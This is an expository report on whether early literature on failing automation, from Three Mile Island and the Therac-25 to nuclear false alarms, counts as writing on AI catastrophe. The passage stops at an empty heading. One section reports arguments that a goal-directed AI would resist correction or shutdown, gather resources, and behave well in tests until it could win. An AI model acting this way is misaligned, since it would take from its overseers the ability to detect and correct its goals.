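# Whether early writing on unreliable automation counts as writing on AI catastrophe

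## The claim that almost nothing had been written

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause worldwide harm, up to and including human extinction. Laboratories, governments and academics now write about it often, but in 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit, suggested that writing on the subject had barely begun, because he had looked for major works to cite and found none. Yet by then engineers, sociologists and computer scientists had spent decades writing about automated systems that fail, and some of them had warned that such a failure could start a nuclear war. Whether their work counts as writing on AI catastrophe depends largely on how broadly one defines the subject, and Yudkowsky defined it narrowly.

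### What Yudkowsky claimed

Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that there was “virtually no discussion in the existing technical literature” of the global catastrophic risks of AI. He explained that he cited no major works on the subject because, as far as he could discern, there were “no existing major works to cite (as of January 2006)”. Both remarks appear in a draft, dated 31 August 2006, of his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

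The chapter was published in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, without the remark in its introduction. The closest passage comes about thirty pages later, where Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that AI researchers still did not see "Friendly AI" as part of their problem, and that he could give no reference for this because one cannot cite an absence of literature. Friendly AI is his term for the knowledge needed to build a powerful AI with beneficial motives, and for the AI itself. The draft's claim was therefore about a lack of writing on the danger, while the book's is about a lack of work on a remedy. A paper that predicted disaster but proposed no remedy would be evidence against the draft's claim but not the book's. The record of concern bears on the draft's claim that before about 2008 academics had written almost nothing about AI as a global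 catastrophic risk, which this report calls the sparseness claim.

The claim has several qualifiers, each of which excludes a different kind of counterexample. *Technical literature* ordinarily means the journals, proceedings and textbooks in which researchers address each other. Novels about murderous robots do not count against that part of the claim, and neither do self-published reports from advocacy groups. Yudkowsky had published a nearly book-length report through his own institute in 2001 and evidently did not think it counted. The word "virtually" also allows for exceptions, so one stray paper would not refute the claim.

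*Major works* is looser in that it omits the word “technical”, so a substantial popular book about the risk would count. It is stricter in that short pieces would not count, however many a critic collected. Yudkowsky writes in the printed chapter that his literature search found mainly brief, non-technical papers with no connection to each other. The only major reference they shared was Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which come from a 1942 science-fiction story. Ten more papers of that kind would add to Yudkowsky's evidence. However, he names no databases or search terms in the passage, and a search for writing on benevolent machine minds would probably have missed engineers who wrote about software faults in different terms.

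Most of the disagreement is about what *artificial intelligence* means. Yudkowsky uses the term for "minds-in-general, or optimization processes in general", meaning processes that push the world towards some outcome. A program that mistakes a radar echo for a missile does not do this, so on his usage an account of a faulty warning computer is not about AI. Two footnotes in the printed chapter show how strictly he applied this restriction. One concerns a 2006 special issue of the journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems* on machine ethics, in which Colin Allen and two co-authors remarked that engineered systems already make decisions that can affect people's lives. Yudkowsky conceded that machine ethics had now gained recognition, but the articles dealt with near-term systems for particular domains, and he doubted that the question of global risk had gained recognition too.

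The other footnote is more awkward for Yudkowsky. The 2003 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, had a section on the ethics and risks of AI that mentioned runaway machine intelligence and called for research soon. That is discussion in the technical literature by any standard. Yudkowsky treated it as very much the exception, which is fair for a section in a final chapter, but the claim does need the qualifier "virtually".

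### What counts as a global catastrophe

The remaining qualifier is *global catastrophe*. Bostrom and Cirkovic admit that "global catastrophic risk" lacks a sharp definition. They use it for a risk that might "inflict serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does 10 billion dollars of damage would not qualify. An influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars would, even if some region of the world escapes unscathed. They deliberately leave the range in between vague. Seth Baum (2009), who reviewed the volume for *Risk Analysis*, took 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars as the definition, which is a firmer threshold than the editors set.

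They also sort risks by scope and intensity. Scope runs from personal through local and global to trans-generational, where a disaster affects everyone who could come to exist later. Intensity runs from imperceptible through endurable to terminal. A global catastrophic risk is at least global in scope and at least endurable in intensity, though "endurable" still means significant harm. Existential risks are the extreme subset that threaten to extinguish intelligent life that originated on Earth, or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic were global catastrophes under this scheme, but not existential ones.

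The definition does not specify a cause. The editors' list of candidates includes nuclear accidents, scientific experiments that get out of control, volcanic eruptions and worldwide tyranny. A nuclear war that began with a computer fault would therefore qualify as easily as one that a hostile machine planned. The volume puts Yudkowsky's chapter under risks from unintended consequences and nuclear war under risks from hostile acts, but Bostrom and Cirkovic say these divisions are a convenience and often fairly arbitrary.

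The scale of harm keeps most of the automation literature off the list, but not the part that deals with nuclear weapons. A software fault that kills a handful of hospital patients, or an automatic control that brings down an airliner with a few hundred people on board, falls well below the 10,000 deaths of the editors' lower illustration. Writing about computers in nuclear warning and command deals with harm above the upper one, so it can be excluded only by the meaning of “artificial intelligence”.

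### Why the gap existed

Yudkowsky's explanation in the printed chapter is partly historical. The 1955 proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project contains the first recorded use of the phrase "artificial intelligence". The proposers planned to study language, abstraction, creativity and self-improvement, and expected a significant advance from a summer's work. They did not mention safety, even to dismiss it. Yudkowsky notes that the proposal came before the thalidomide births, the Asilomar conference on biotechnology and the Chernobyl accident. He thinks that if someone had first proposed AI fifty years later, somebody else would have demanded to know how they planned to manage the risks.

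Yudkowsky also gave a reason based on how the field had developed. Researchers had improved neural networks and evolutionary programming by slow tweaking over decades, without thinking about long-term safety. Users cannot tell how a neural network reaches its decisions. Evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by random variation and selection, may produce code that does what its makers ask in tests but also does something else. Yudkowsky feared that the field would end up with powerful methods unsuitable for building a safe system and would have to redo thirty years of work. He compared this to the Y2K problem, the date fault that programmers had to remove from old software before the year 2000. He said Y2K was not a global catastrophe, but the precedent he chose was still a case of ordinary unreliable software.

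Another reason is AI's reputation for huge promises and failed delivery, which Yudkowsky blames on how easily people believe they understand intelligence. They hear the word and think of a clever professor, when they should think of whatever separates humans from mice, so they underrate what a greater intelligence could do. The topic is also hard to discuss rigorously. There are no actuarial tables for it, as there are for asteroid strikes, and nobody can calculate an upper bound on the risk from a well-confirmed model, as physicists can for proposed accidents in particle colliders.

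This is a plausible account of why AI researchers had not written about catastrophe. Baum, who was outside the institute, agreed on a related point, counting AI among the “exotic” risks that lacked strong institutional research support. But the lack of writing about AI catastrophe was partly a lack of writing about global catastrophes of any kind. Baum names five earlier works on global catastrophic risk in general, and only three of them date from before 2006.

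### The works on goal-directed machines

The claim that almost nothing had been written allows for a few works, and eight usually represent them. These eight concern goal-directed systems, which select actions for their expected contribution to some outcome and change those actions when obstacles appear. A strict count of early writing on AI catastrophe includes only works in which such systems come to outmatch the people who oversee them.

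The oldest is a 1951 talk by the mathematician Alan Turing, “Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory”, which stayed unpublished in his lifetime. Turing expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. He gave this a few lines at the end and did not explain how it would happen.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines could overtake people in “Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine,” published in 1965 in the research serial *Advances in Computers*. He argued that a machine clever enough to design better machines would start an “intelligence explosion” and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In a 1970 article in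 the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, Good argued that the consequences would be so large that even a small chance of such a machine justified discussing safeguards, and he wanted an association to take up the subject. Both pieces were academic, but only the first appeared where computer scientists would naturally look.

Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (Harvard University Press, 1988) is the only item from before 2006 with an obvious claim to be a major work. Moravec, a roboticist, predicted that machines would match human ability within about half a century and expected them eventually to displace their makers. He rather welcomed this, as parents might welcome their children's success. Whether the book is about a catastrophe depends on whether the reader shares his attitude, and it is hard to call it a study of risk.

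Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, presented "The Coming Technological Singularity" at a symposium in 1993, and NASA printed it in the proceedings. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He also doubted that anyone could confine such an intelligence. Yudkowsky cites Vinge with approval in the same draft in which he says there are no major works, so he knew this literature and thought it too slight to count as major.

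Yudkowsky's own report, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), is the longest treatment on the list apart from Moravec's. In it he set out to describe a design for an AI with benevolent goals. He ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail once the AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain an advanced AI by force. Safety would therefore have to come from the AI's goals. The Singularity Institute published the report itself, without academic peer review.

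The philosopher Nick Bostrom's “Existential Risks” appeared in 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a small academic journal with roots in the transhumanist movement. It surveys many ways humanity might end, including a badly programmed superintelligence whose makers give it a mistaken goal, which it pursues at their expense. AI takes up a modest share of the article. Stephen Omohundro's “The Basic AI Drives”, from the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008, is entirely about AI. Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that unless their designers took care to prevent it, systems of very different designs would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against alteration and acquire resources. He gave the example of a robot built to play chess, which he argued would resist being switched off.

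Omohundro's paper came too late to count against a statement about January 2006. Of the other seven, only Good's 1965 chapter appeared in a research publication on computing, which is very little for four decades. With its qualifiers, the claim that almost nothing had been written holds up well, with Moravec as the debatable case. The boundaries of such a list are unclear, however, because some writers, including Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky, discussed faulty machinery and machines that pursue goals in the same pages.

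### From a wrong goal to resisted correction

These scattered works build towards one argument, which Yudkowsky and Omohundro stated most fully. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues later condensed it into a few pages in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010).

The argument starts by separating a system's ability from its aims. High intelligence makes a system good at reaching outcomes but does not determine which ones it pursues. The system's makers have to decide that, and they can make mistakes that do not show. In his 2001 report, Yudkowsky mentions a scenario that sceptics liked to raise, in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and the AI turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in it. The request was innocuous, but it left out everything else that people care about,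 which made no difference while the machine was weak.

Energy and matter are useful for almost any goal, and humans need the same resources to survive. Yudkowsky and colleagues therefore describe such a system as indifferent to humans, and reject the film plot in which robots rebel out of resentment. The system will use the sunlight that farms need if that serves its goal better than leaving it to them.

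Correction enters the calculation the same way sunlight does. Suppose the system estimates a 90 per cent chance of reaching the outcome if its operators leave it alone, and a 1 per cent chance if they rewrite its goal. Even without an instinct of self-preservation, preventing the rewrite is then the better action by the system's own measure, as long as doing so lowers the chance of success by less than 89 points. Yudkowsky and colleagues give the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill, because he judges the pill by his current values. An AI with a mistaken goal would likewise judge a repair by that goal.

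If an AI system openly resisted its operators while they were still stronger, it would fail. A system that foresees this does better to behave well until it is strong enough to succeed, so tests during development may show nothing wrong. Good's intelligence explosion could make this worse by leaving operators less time before they can no longer intervene. In the printed chapter, Yudkowsky concludes that an AI whose goals work in an unforeseen way “may actively resist our attempts to correct it” and, if it is smarter than a human, will probably win.

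The argument is conditional, and he presents the outcome as avoidable by design. It applies only to a system that weighs the consequences of its actions far enough ahead to have a reason to resist its own repair, and that is capable enough to resist successfully. None of the eight works tested the reasoning by experiment, and before 2008 nobody had a machine on which to test it. The reasoning rests on what it means to pursue a goal well.

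A warning computer that reports missiles where there are none satisfies neither condition, because it pursues no outcome and doesn't resist being switched off. This is unreliable automation, in which a machine does a task without step-by-step human control and causes harm by failing at it. Yet if its false report led to a nuclear war, the war could kill many times more than 10 million people, which would make it a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition. Counting both kinds of writing together would put the people who warned of such failures on the same list as Good, Vinge and Omohundro. The question is whether they belong there or were writing about a different danger that happened to involve computers.

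## What was written about unreliable automation

Most people who wrote about failing automation before 2008 were psychologists, sociologists and engineers who studied accidents in factories, power stations, aircraft and hospitals. Some looked for the causes in the people who watch the machines, others in the structure of whole plants, in software, or in the instructions that software carries out. A few thought the danger was very great. But whether they belong beside Good and Omohundro also depends on whether they were writing about AI and whether they thought of the machine as having aims of its own.

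### People left to watch machines

Designers often automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about process plants, pointed out that designers then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong, and Bainbridge thought that automation itself made people bad at both.

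Taking over from an automated system is hard because skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. An experienced operator who has only watched the process for a long time may have become an inexperienced one. He also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators on manual control might come in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that. He usually takes over because of a fault, which demands more skill than normal operation, and by then he has less. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

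Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot attend for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

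Bainbridge saw a more serious difficulty in asking an operator to monitor a computer's decisions. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging that either, so Bainbridge called the monitoring "an impossible task".

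She suggested that operators spend part of each shift on manual control, or practise on simulators. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can stop it. If a person has to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. For failures that develop within seconds, as in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever the expense. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

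### Accidents built into a system

Charles Perrow, a sociologist of organisations, came to the subject through the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. He wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the accident and published an article, *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). He had found no coherent theory of accidents in engineering or social science, so he set out to supply one in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

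The theory rests on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity is the extent to which its parts can affect one another in ways that are unfamiliar, unplanned or invisible to the people who run it. Where interactions are linear instead, people can see what has failed and understand what follows. Tight coupling is a lack of slack. A tightly coupled process has to finish within a certain time once it has started, and trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. Perrow used the two properties as the axes of a chart, and these are some of the systems he placed on it:

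| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear power stations, chemical plants, military early warning |
| Loose coupling | Post offices | Universities |

A dam failure may be terrible, but it is easy to understand, because a component gave way and nobody could isolate it. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, as Perrow noted, so a fault can show up far from where it began. A university also has many unexpected interactions, but it has enough slack for people to sort them out.

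Three Mile Island falls in the top right-hand corner. The trouble began outside the reactor, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started, but workers had left the valves on their pipes closed after maintenance, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to let it out. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open. In the control room, the valve's indicator light went out. The operators took this to mean that the valve had shut, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to shut.

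Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Meanwhile, another gauge indicated that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, as they had been trained to do, and part of the core melted.

Each of these faults was small and had a backup, but the operators were overwhelmed by a combination of failures that nobody had foreseen. Perrow therefore thought it unfair to blame them, since they had acted reasonably on what their instruments showed. He called this a normal accident, meaning that the structure of the system makes such accidents unavoidable in the long run, even if they are rare.

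Engineers usually respond to an accident by adding warnings and safeguards. Perrow argued that these add complexity and so may create new kinds of accident. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which happened during a test of a safety system, fits his argument well. It is also hard to solve the problem by changing the organisation, because unpredictable interactions require operators who are free to act on their own judgement, while tight coupling requires central control. Perrow did allow that some systems, such as air traffic control, had become less complex and less tightly coupled through better organisation and equipment.

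The theory's weakness is that Perrow placed systems on the chart by judgement, without a scale for either property, so a critic can always suspect that a plant counts as complex only because it has had an accident. Still, Perrow makes a claim about design that Bainbridge does not: in some plants, even well-rested and well-trained operators will eventually meet a failure that they cannot understand in time.

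### Faults in software and faults in requirements

Bainbridge and Perrow said little about faults inside a computer. The standard case of such faults involves the Therac-25, a machine made by the Canadian company AECL that treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Eleven hospitals and clinics in Canada and the United States installed one. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist, and Clark Turner, her doctoral student and a lawyer, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

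They knew most about two accidents at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986 an operator there typed "x" for X-ray when she wanted "e" for electron, and corrected the mistake within eight seconds. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, but because of a programming error it checked for corrections only during the first part of that time, so it kept the beam settings for X-rays. A separate routine did read the correction and moved the turntable, which held the equipment that shapes the beam, to the position for electrons. The program did not check that the two settings matched.

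The patient was due to receive 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and an underdose. The operator could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. She was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later.

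Three weeks after that accident she made the same quick correction with another patient, who also died. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could reproduce the fault, which took practice because they had to type fast enough. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast. The company's first remedy was to tell users to pull the "cursor up" key off the keyboard and tape its contacts open.

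An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software fault, but it hurt nobody because independent circuits and mechanical interlocks kept the beam off when the settings were wrong. A physicist in Chicago noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began to use it, and he traced this to their unusual ways of editing the screen. AECL decided not to duplicate all of the Therac-20's safety hardware on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

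This is one reason why Leveson and Turner refused to blame the accidents on a single bug. Another is that a different bug caused the last accident, and fixing the one found at Tyler would not have removed it. In January 1987, at Yakima in Washington State, the program skipped a safety check because a counter had returned to zero. The program added one to the counter on every pass and skipped the check whenever the counter was at zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the operator happened to press a button during one of those passes. A patient who should have received 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

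AECL had also settled on causes too quickly. After an overdose at Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, it blamed a switch, although its engineers could not make the switch fail. It then told hospitals that its repair had made the machine safer by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient at Yakima developed strange burns that December, the staff did not believe the machine could have caused them, partly because they had read that claim.

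Leveson and Turner add that blaming an accident on software error leaves only two remedies, writing perfect software or using none, and they consider both too pessimistic. Complex software will always contain another bug, and designers should therefore arrange the whole machine so that no single error can kill. System safety, the engineering discipline that takes this approach, treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and the organisation around it.

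The Therac-25 was unusual because its program contained coding errors. According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, for instance when nobody has told the programmers about a condition the system will meet. Leveson made the same point in her textbook *Safeware* (1995). One of her examples, which she used again in her lecture notes, *Software System Safety* (2004), is a chemical reactor in which a computer controlled both the catalyst and the cooling water.

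The programmers were told to make the computer leave every setting as it was and sound an alarm if anything went wrong in the plant. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It had just added catalyst to the reactor and only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. It left both settings alone, as the specification required, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. No component had failed, so more reliable components would not have helped.

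An accident at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 followed the same pattern. The software of a Lufthansa A320 blocked the reverse thrust and the spoilers, which help an aircraft to stop, until sensors confirmed that it was on the ground. The rule was sensible, since using either in flight could be disastrous. But the runway was wet and the wind came from an unfavourable direction, so the sensors confirmed the landing several seconds late. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

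Testing is unlikely to reveal omissions of this kind, because testers work from the same requirements as programmers. It is also too slow to confirm very low failure rates. In *Accidents waiting to happen* (1995), a review of *Safeware* for what is now Times Higher Education, Jonathan Bowen wrote that standards could demand a failure rate of one in a billion hours (more than 100,000 years of continuous running), while testing seemed able to show only about one in ten thousand hours (a little over a year). Leveson relied instead on hazard analysis, in which engineers start with the harm they want to prevent and work back through everything that could lead to it.

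### What the RISKS Forum collected

Bowen reviewed Leveson's book together with one by Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International. Neumann collected accidents of every kind, and began doing so publicly because of a dispute about nuclear defence. Some council members of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, wanted it to condemn President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, as too risky, but their colleagues would not agree. According to *The Dean of Disaster*, Garfinkel's 1993 profile for *Wired*, the ACM's president proposed a compromise and asked Neumann to create a forum on the risks of computers to the public.

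The RISKS Forum started in August 1985 as a mailing list. Readers sent in incidents and arguments, and Neumann selected and edited them, added comments and sent out an issue several times a week. He also kept an index of cases, which drew on a newsletter he had founded in 1976. His *Computer-Related Risks* (1995) summarised and analysed many of these cases. By then the forum had an estimated 100,000 readers, though Neumann told Garfinkel he had no idea how many there were.

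The forum covered any use of computers that might accidentally cause the loss of life, property or money, from plane crashes and faulty medical equipment to garage-door openers and answering machines. Neumann's favourite case was the 1980 collapse of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, when a few corrupted bits and some design flaws made one node contaminate its neighbours until the whole network ran out of memory. He concluded, much as Perrow did, that in some systems more than half the code exists to cope with failures and much of it never runs in normal operation, so the code meant to make the system reliable is largely untested.

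The collection is good evidence that certain failures keep happening, but it cannot show how often, because readers sent in what caught their attention.

### Artificial intelligence by name

Bainbridge does not mention AI. Perrow's theory does not depend on it, since his two properties apply to a post office as well as to a computer. AI does not appear in the chapter titles of *Safeware* or the headings of Neumann's book, although Neumann has a section on robots.

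His forum did discuss AI. The first issue had an item on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Pentagon programme that funded military AI research. The second issue, *RISKS-1.2* (1985), had one titled "Risks in AI Diagnostic Aids". John McCarthy, who had helped write the Dartmouth proposal thirty years earlier, joined the same issue's discussion of missile defence.

Engineers' worries about AI at the time were mostly about expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. These programs were moving from offices into plants, where a wrong answer could do physical damage. A workshop in Swansea in September 1988 discussed how to build them for running processes and how to obtain and represent the knowledge they needed. Its proceedings are *Artificial Intelligence in Real-Time Control*.

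M. G. Rodd, under whose name the proceedings appeared, later addressed safety directly in a 1994 paper, "Safe AI: is this possible?". Control engineers were therefore using the phrase "safe AI" some years before the Singularity Institute existed. *Safe AI* (2022), a paper on engineering methods for AI that learns, has almost the same title as Rodd's. Other engineers hoped that AI would make plants safer. In *Artificial Intelligence In Safety Engineering* (1994), for example, Zerkani and Baker wanted to use it as a tool for the safety engineer.

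Expert systems are a hard case for Leveson's method. An engineer shows that a system is safe by comparing what it does with what it should do. But people often turned to expert systems because they could not fully state what the system should do and had to rely on a specialist's rules of thumb. Engineers discussed this problem with AI in technical publications, so people were writing about AI and safety before 2000. This writing doesn't contradict the sparseness claim, which concerns only global catastrophe, because a fault in one plant's control program is a local danger.

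### Aims and the scale of harm

None of these writers said the machine had aims. Leveson and Turner come closest when they write that the Therac-25's software "lied" to its operators, but they put the word in quotation marks. They meant that the screen showed a low dose when the actual dose was enormous.

Bainbridge comes closer to the later worry in another way. The computer she describes already outmatches its human overseer in speed and in the number of things it takes into account, which is half of what a strict count requires. But it follows its rules and has no stake in the result, so it doesn't meet the other half. The chemical reactor resembles Yudkowsky's story of the Riemann hypothesis because the instruction in each left out something that mattered, but the reactor's computer had no reason to stop an operator from opening the water valve.

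In the tenth-anniversary issue of the RISKS Digest (1995), a reader named Raymond Turney argued that people worried too much about malfunctions. He said manufacturers, airlines and regulators all want to prevent crashes, so they will work on faulty aircraft software anyway. He was more concerned that computers working as designed would erode privacy, because better engineering would only make that problem worse. In his argument, competent machines can be more dangerous than faulty ones, but they serve the aims of the people who use them.

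In 1993, Leveson and Turner described the Therac-25 accidents, which harmed six people, as the most serious computer-related accidents so far, "at least nonmilitary and admitted". Bowen was surprised that computers had killed so few people, and compared the six with the thousands who died in the chemical leak at Bhopal in India, in which computers played no part. He expected the number to rise as computers spread. The publisher of *Safeware* wrote about systems with the potential for "large-scale destruction of life and environment". The death toll at Bhopal was still far below the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic gave as a clear case of a global catastrophe.

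Turney thought that counting accidents could mislead here as well. Train wrecks made the headlines in the nineteenth century, but railways did far more harm by letting governments mobilise mass armies for the two world wars.

The writers did consider harm on that scale when they wrote about military systems. Perrow put early-warning systems in the same corner of his chart as nuclear power stations, and he wanted society to give up both nuclear weapons and nuclear power. According to the contents list in *RISKS-1.46* (1986), the first issue of the RISKS Forum covered the software engineer David Parnas's part in the dispute over missile defence. A failure in such military systems could contribute to a nuclear war even if the computer responsible were not intelligent.

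## Computer error and accidental nuclear war

In the 1980s, several computer scientists wrote about systems whose failure could start a nuclear war. They could draw on real incidents in which American warning computers had falsely reported Soviet missiles.

### The false alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American centre for detecting missile attacks, indicated that an attack had begun. The data came from a test tape of a simulated attack. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, wrote that the computer reading the tape was connected to the live warning system because of human error. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, attributed more of the fault to the machinery, writing that an operator mounted a training tape on a spare computer, which took over automatically when the primary one had trouble.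 The alert lasted six minutes. Ten fighter aircraft took off from bases in the northern United States and Canada. The duty officers held an emergency conference and realised that a computer was at fault.

At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and then a display in the Pentagon showed submarine missiles again. About 100 bomber crews started their engines on the controller's orders, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. The senior duty officers doubted the warning because the displays followed no logical pattern and differed between command posts. They cancelled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds.

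NORAD left the equipment unchanged, hoping the error would recur, and three days later it did. Engineers traced it to one failed chip in a machine that passed messages from NORAD to the other command posts. To test the lines, this machine constantly sent messages in the form of an attack report, with a zero for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, random digits replaced the zero. The messages carried none of the standard checks that would have exposed the error.

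The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 depended more heavily on one person. A warning satellite registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches, and the system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later said that he had decided within about five minutes, before ground radar could confirm or rule out an attack, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to involve only five missiles.

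This incident became public only in the 1990s, so writers in the 1980s could not use it. Borning tried to find out whether Soviet warning systems had failed in the same way as the American ones, but could not. He relied instead on the Soviet shootdown of a Korean airliner in the same month as this incident, which suggested to him that the Soviet command system had problems too.

Borning did not think the American alarms had brought the country anywhere near launching its missiles. The officers had time to notice that something was wrong, and NORAD's procedures required a second, independent kind of sensor to confirm an attack. When Petrov made his decision, no second kind of sensor had confirmed or ruled out an attack.

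### How a false alarm could start a war

Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, published his article in the monthly *Communications of the ACM*. He asked when a false alarm would become dangerous. One danger was that the two sides' forces reacted to each other. A single faulty chip had set bombers and missile crews in motion across the United States. The Soviet Union could have seen some of this activity and raised its own readiness, and the Americans would then have seen that. In 1980 an assistant secretary of defence said "I'm going to duck that question" when reporters asked him about this danger.

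Borning therefore treated the American and Soviet forces as one system, which he described using Perrow's idea of tight coupling. In calm times the system had enough human checks to absorb an error or two, but in a crisis officers would be less willing to blame the computer and more likely to see unrelated events as parts of a pattern. He gave the example of the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Russian fleet on the move. The jets were a flock of swans, and the other reports also had innocent explanations, but an American general reportedly feared that together they might trigger NATO's plan for a massive nuclear attack.

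There was also little time to check a warning. A missile took about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and radar could detect it about halfway through. The American Pershing II missiles in Europe gave the Soviet Union twelve minutes or less to respond. Missiles had also become accurate enough to threaten other missiles in their silos, which made it tempting to adopt launch on warning, the policy of firing one's own missiles before the enemy's warheads land. Under that policy, a country would launch a real attack in response to a false warning if nobody caught the error in time.

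The physicist Richard Garwin had proposed a limited version, in which about 50 missiles would launch unarmed when satellite sensors detected an attack, then arm themselves in flight on a coded command. He calculated that even if a thousand random signals arrived every minute, the risk of one matching the code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the calculation in a narrow sense but thought it very misleading, because it covered only one of the many things that could go wrong. Garwin's plan did without the second kind of sensor, and it did not account for what the Soviet Union might do if it saw 50 missiles approaching, armed or not.

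American officials called launch on warning an option and declined to say more. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, told Congress that the forces were in practice already set up for it. Borning expected a country that adopted the policy to switch it on only in a crisis. The country would then be relying on its warning system at the worst possible time, after in effect admitting that it did not trust it.

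He then asked whether better engineering could remove the danger. Chips fail, operators make mistakes, and repairs to a program often introduce new faults. Spare equipment helps, but it adds complexity. The first space shuttle had four identical computers and a fifth as backup. A correction to an earlier timing fault left a 1 in 67 chance that they would start out of step, which delayed the launch.

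Borning worried most about faults in the specification, the statement of what a system should do. On 5 October 1960, NORAD's system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty because a radar in Greenland had picked up the rising moon. Nobody had thought of the moon when specifying the system, so a program that met its specification perfectly would have made the same mistake.

Ordinary use exposes faults like that one fairly quickly, since the moon rises every day. But a nuclear command system also has to work when both sides are on high alert, and Borning pointed out that nobody could test it under those conditions without going through repeated dangerous crises. The highest level of American warning conference, which brings in the president, had never met.

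Borning argued that there was considerable doubt about whether these systems could be reliable enough, and that the size of the disaster made this doubt unacceptable. He did not claim to prove that they would fail, and he gave no probability. He thought that a computer error on its own was probably not a primary risk, but he feared one during a crisis, with each side's alert prompting the other to raise its own. He concluded that the threat of nuclear war was a political problem and needed a political solution.

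### Software for a missile shield

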